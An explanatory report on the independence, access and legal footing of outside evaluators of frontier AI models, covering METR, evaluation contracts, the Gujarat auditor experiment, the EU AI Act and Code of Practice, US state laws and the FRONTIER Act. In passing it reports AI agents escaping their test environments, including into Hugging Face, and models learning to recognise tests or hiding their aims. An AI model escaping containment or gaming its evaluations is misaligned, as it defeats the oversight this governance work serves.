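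A good reputation seems to help evaluators so far. METR had published embarrassing findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI before either company gave it an embedded role. But readers will find it harder to tell evaluators apart as money draws newcomers into the field.

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and that some decline. METR accepts free usage but no payment, even for the Hugging Face investigation. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.

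METR can afford to refuse a developer's fee. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC reported. Commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Commercial evaluators have to find customers or investors. Vals AI, which raised money that same August, nearly quadrupled its staff during 2026. Accenture has an interest in keeping both its fee from Anthropic and its other business with the company. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

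Evaluators and developers also have personal ties. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and it disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. It recently adopted a policy of weighing the skills a project needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the developers at some point in their careers. An evaluator that hired only people with no connections to the industry would be independent but might not know what to look for.

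Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set out four conditions that evaluators of the most advanced models should meet: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, does not meet the independence condition because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work was important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

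Anthropic also compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But regulators choose those examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor comes from a two-year experiment that researchers ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

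Since 1996, factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its waste water and smoke. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one typically cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

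The experiment covered 473 factories, and about half of them kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
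4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just below it. The re-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

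Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported more pollution at factories where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at those under the old system, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

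The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it, which had the most to fear from the regulator. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a factory's utilities, compared with under 10% for pollution less than 1.5 times the limit.

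Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefit estimate especially rests on strong assumptions.

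### What carries over to AI

The auditors' incentive is the part of the Gujarat case that applies best to AI evaluation. An auditor who needs next year's contract has a reason to please the company it audits, and in Gujarat neither certificates nor rotation removed that reason. Duflo and colleagues think every market for outside audits has this problem, and in every such market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. The pressure is more likely to affect how they word a report or which questions they choose, as METR has acknowledged about some of its own drafting.

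Re-checks would work for some AI tests, since a second evaluator can run the same hacking test on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But no existing test shows whether a company manages its risks well or whether a model is hiding its aims. A bonus for accuracy would therefore reward evaluators mainly for the questions that are easiest to check, much as pay for test scores can lead a teacher to neglect what the tests don't measure. The second evaluator would also need access to the model, so the developer would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets.

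Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. The experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, all taking the same standard measurements. There are a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and many are specialists. SecureBio's biologists, for example, would be a poor choice to examine a monitoring system for AI agents. A regulator could instead choose at random from the two or three qualified organisations in each field. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor first has to learn a client's books, and this would also suit embedded evaluators.

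A central pool would be fairly easy to copy. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a pool could pay for one at each of five developers with perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year. METR alone raised far more than that in six months. However, money is a smaller part of the problem in AI than it was in Gujarat. METR takes no fee, yet it still needs a developer's permission for access. An evaluator with only four days is also limited to the work it can do in that time, regardless of who assigns and pays it.

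Gujarat's regulator could also order factories to take part, yet roughly three in ten of those in the study submitted no audit in a given year. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can turn down an evaluator it did not choose. The regulator, which could cut off a factory's electricity, also punished the worst polluters, and those were the ones that cleaned up. Accurate reports about AI developers would go mainly to customers, investors and journalists, who can embarrass a company but can't impose that kind of penalty.

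Anthropic has proposed legislation that would limit developers' choice of evaluator. The largest developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep them from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under a law passed in Illinois, the largest developers will have to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports. They will still choose and hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

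## Standards and laws that set terms from outside the contract

Suppose an evaluation agreement gives an evaluator 20 business days with each new model. On the fourth day, the developer hears that a rival is about to release something similar and asks to end the evaluation early. The evaluator agrees because it hopes to test the next model too. If only the contract requires the 20 days, the two parties can waive them without anyone else's approval. If a law requires them, a developer that releases the model on the fifth day breaks the law even with the evaluator's consent, and a regulator can fine it. The regulator then has the role that the patients' charity had in the hospital contract, and the parties cannot remove that role by changing their agreement.

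A legal requirement also changes the access game, in which a developer gained 1 by withholding access. An expected fine of more than 1 makes withholding unprofitable. Because its rivals face the same fine, a developer has less reason to fear that they will cut their own tests short and release first.

A law takes a term out of negotiation only if it spells that term out. If it requires "access" without specifying to what or for how long, the parties will still bargain over those details. A regulator can also waive a rule by not enforcing it, and companies or other governments may press it to do so.

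The existing instruments differ greatly in how firmly they bind developers. This table starts with the firmest:

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | What happens if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; give the European Commission access for its own evaluations | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales; the Commission can keep a model off the market |
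| US state laws | Publish a safety framework and follow it; in Illinois, also commission audits from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU Code of Practice | Bring in external evaluators for the most capable models | The developer must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act |
| Government testing agreements | Share models with a state institute | Nothing in law |
| AEF-1 | Nothing directly, because evaluators adopt it | The evaluator can refuse the work or tell readers what was missing |
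| White House accord | Work with an external auditor | Public criticism |

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is optional, and developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

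Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement simplifies the law, because the detailed duty is in the Code, and a developer that had not signed it could try to persuade the Commission that its internal tests were good enough.

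Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The Code allows two exceptions:

- **The model is no more dangerous than an earlier one.** The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, its benchmark scores must be no higher than those of a model already judged safe, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk.
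- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It may then go ahead, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The think tank interface had argued for a rule much like the second exception, which would exempt a developer only after a four-week search for an evaluator. In both cases the developer makes the judgement first. The second exception also leaves a gap, since a developer's search may fail because no good evaluator will accept its terms.

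Under the Code, evaluators should get "adequate access to the model to conduct the model evaluations", including, "as appropriate", its internal activations, its raw output probabilities, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data and past test results. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which leaves open how much access a given test needs. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels are an attempt to fill this gap.

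The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a shorter test does not automatically violate it. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of that period. OpenAI would have to explain why four days were adequate, but it could point to other tests or to work on earlier versions.

The Code is stricter about the privacy of tests. Developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without the evaluator's express permission. This addresses the worry that a developer will train its next model on the test, provided somebody can check what data the developer keeps.

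To count as independent, an evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. This is looser than the evaluators' open letter, which ruled out other significant business with the developer. Accenture could argue that it is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee. A small firm with one big client would have more trouble showing independence, even if it had no other dealings with that client.

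After release, signatories to the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. They can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI's published contract clauses set no deadline for its approval of publication. The Code's limit applies to the free access after release, and its appendix on pre-release evaluations has no equivalent.

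### What the Commission can demand for itself

In May 2026, the European Commission could examine new models only if developers offered access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to require access. It may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and may appoint independent experts to do so, according to its *Article 92* page.

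Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access and set the deadline for it. This access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

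On paper, these terms are better than any that METR or Apollo has negotiated. The developer can object that an expert is unsuitable, but the Commission chooses. If the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Finding independent experts may be harder for the Commission than getting access. When it judges independence, it must consider any contract an expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have one, so the people who know the most about unreleased models tend to have ties that count against them. The Commission can also appoint members of its own scientific panel.

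The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, covering security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. ECO reported Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. On 4 December Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

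### The dispute over research

The AI Act exempts research activities, and the two companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. They say it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources offered a slightly different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

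Under the official's reading, an experiment stays outside the law until it goes wrong, so the law gives no one a right to inspect it beforehand, when an evaluator would be most useful. Bloomberg's version would apply earlier, because it treats the poor preparation as the breach.

The Code partly avoids the problem because its signatories promise to go ahead with developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, and to track serious incidents throughout the model's life. But if a court sided with the lawyers, the Commission might be unable to fine a developer for breaking that promise inside its own laboratory. Embedded evaluators study training runs and internal use, so much of their work would then depend on contracts alone.

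### California and New York

American state law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, and a report on each new model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law gives evaluators no right of access, and the two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 set up a system for verifiers and auditors but don't require developers to hire them.

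New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A separate bill on third-party verification, which legislators referred to a science and technology committee, defines the verifier as someone the developer engages to check that the developer follows its own framework, according to the Senate.

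These laws make a voluntary policy enforceable in court, unlike the safety commitments of 2023. But the developer still writes the framework, so a company that no longer wants to promise a pause can remove the promise, publish its reasons and comply with what remains. California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause promise in February.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It has two levels of outside review:

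- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months.

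The second review matters more for commitments, because a developer could no longer satisfy it by weakening the framework and then following the weaker version. It also covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally, which the AI Act may not cover.

On access, the bill would entitle the verifier to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo shows how much this would change:

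| Term | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Only employees whom OpenAI approves | Any whom the verifier reasonably needs |
| Documents | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold some for security or intellectual property | Unredacted, if reasonably necessary; the developer may add narrow security rules |
| Limits on access | Apollo lists the questions it could not assess | The report must describe every material limit |
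| Redactions | OpenAI makes them; Apollo may explain their effect | The developer must justify them; a government official can overrule them |

The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. A developer therefore could not read a bad report first and then quietly withdraw, which METR's pilot allowed. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the government within 72 hours, whereas an evaluator under OpenAI's published clauses would need permission to warn anyone about such a risk.

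However, the developer would still choose its verifier, as Gujarat's factories once did. The parties could also argue about what is "reasonably necessary", and the bill sets no minimum number of days for testing a model before release. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of nearly $70 billion, or about $190 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be about half a percent of a day's revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry a developer more. For comparison, the EU's maximum fine on yearly sales of $70 billion would be $2.1 billion.

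The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the bill passed and the federal government enforced it weakly, states could not compensate with such requirements of their own, although their attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the federal law.

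OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

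### What the White House accord leaves open

The six companies that signed the one-page accord of 29 September agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

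The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit pointed out. It also does not specify a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

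Since the reports go to the company's own board, a developer could comply with the accord by paying an auditor of its choice for a narrow review that nobody outside the company reads. Still, several companies made their first public promise about evaluators by signing the accord, and critics can quote it if one of them has no external auditor a year from now.

### AEF-1 and the government institutes

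AEF-1, a standard from the evaluators' side, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. An evaluator that adopts it has a public reason to turn down poor terms. If a developer offers four days for a test, the evaluator can point out that the standard often calls for at least 20 and that competing evaluators have adopted it too. This helps only if those competitors also refuse short tests. The standard cannot compel a developer, and an evaluator may decide that four days are better than none. Readers can still compare the test with the standard if the evaluator reports the shortfall.

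The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is less demanding. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes outside assessments as something members carry out "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, test them with other methods or add expertise. Ten governments, including those of the US and UK, published guidance on third-party evaluators in July 2026 as the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Such guidance can influence what a contract contains, but developers are not required to follow it.

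The American and British institutes test models under arrangements they cannot enforce, though voluntary access can come sooner than access required by law. In May 2026, AISI had already tested Mythos while the Commission was still asking about it. Four months later, however, AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, and it had no legal power to insist. The Commission now has that power, but nobody yet knows whether it could act quickly enough to test a model before release, or what it would do if the US government told a developer to refuse.

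### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers who test AI models have no evaluation agreement. They use ordinary accounts and accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, reverse-engineer the model or extract data in bulk. Testing a safeguard often means trying to bypass it, and the developer can respond by closing the researcher's account or, in principle, suing. The image-generation company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model would reproduce frames from well-known films.

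In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Independent bodies could help decide who qualified for the technical protection. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

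Developers did not adopt the proposal as a common rule. In October 2024, US copyright officials also declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. They reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

The idea did better in Europe, where the Code bans "legal or technical retaliation", which covers both halves of the proposal. The Code also helps researchers by limiting how long a developer can block publication. But it protects only evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria. Anyone who is rejected or never applied still has only the terms of service to rely on. The ban also depends on evaluators meeting certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data.

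### Security, cost and frozen methods

Compulsory access gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it had access to, its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder. The regulation that followed requires outside experts to maintain security protocols. But the power to switch off logging also weakens security, because the records that could reveal an evaluator's questions could also reveal who copied the weights. Keeping the logs and giving them to someone other than the developer would be safer. The FRONTIER Act leaves more control with the developer, which could require its compliance auditor to work on site and restrict the auditor's note-taking.

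Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $5 million audit would add 0.15% to one year's spending. Cost is a more serious problem for small developers, but the bill's thresholds leave them out and the Code lets them ask the EU's AI Office for help. Evaluators are also short of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Even with money, few organisations are able to run long tests, so a law that suddenly required them for every model could leave developers waiting.

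The objection about methods is harder to answer, because a law that names a particular test may still require it after models have learned to recognise it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom (2026) argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Fathom, which has long campaigned for licensed verifiers, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers compete with different methods and allowing the government to revoke the licence of any whose work fails.

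But catastrophes are rare, so failures will seldom expose a bad verifier. Suppose a verifier approves five developers that each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, independently of one another. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A verifier that overlooked all those risks would probably still have a clean record, and developers might prefer it to a stricter one. The government would have to judge the verifier's methods, for example by ordering a second assessment to check the first, as the bill allows.

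A legal minimum can become the norm. If a law required 20 days of access, a developer that might have given an evaluator four months could offer only 20 days and still comply. Laws are therefore better suited to terms that do not depend on current testing methods, such as an evaluator's right to disclose redactions or to report directly to a regulator. The number of days and the kinds of test could go into standards that are easier to update.
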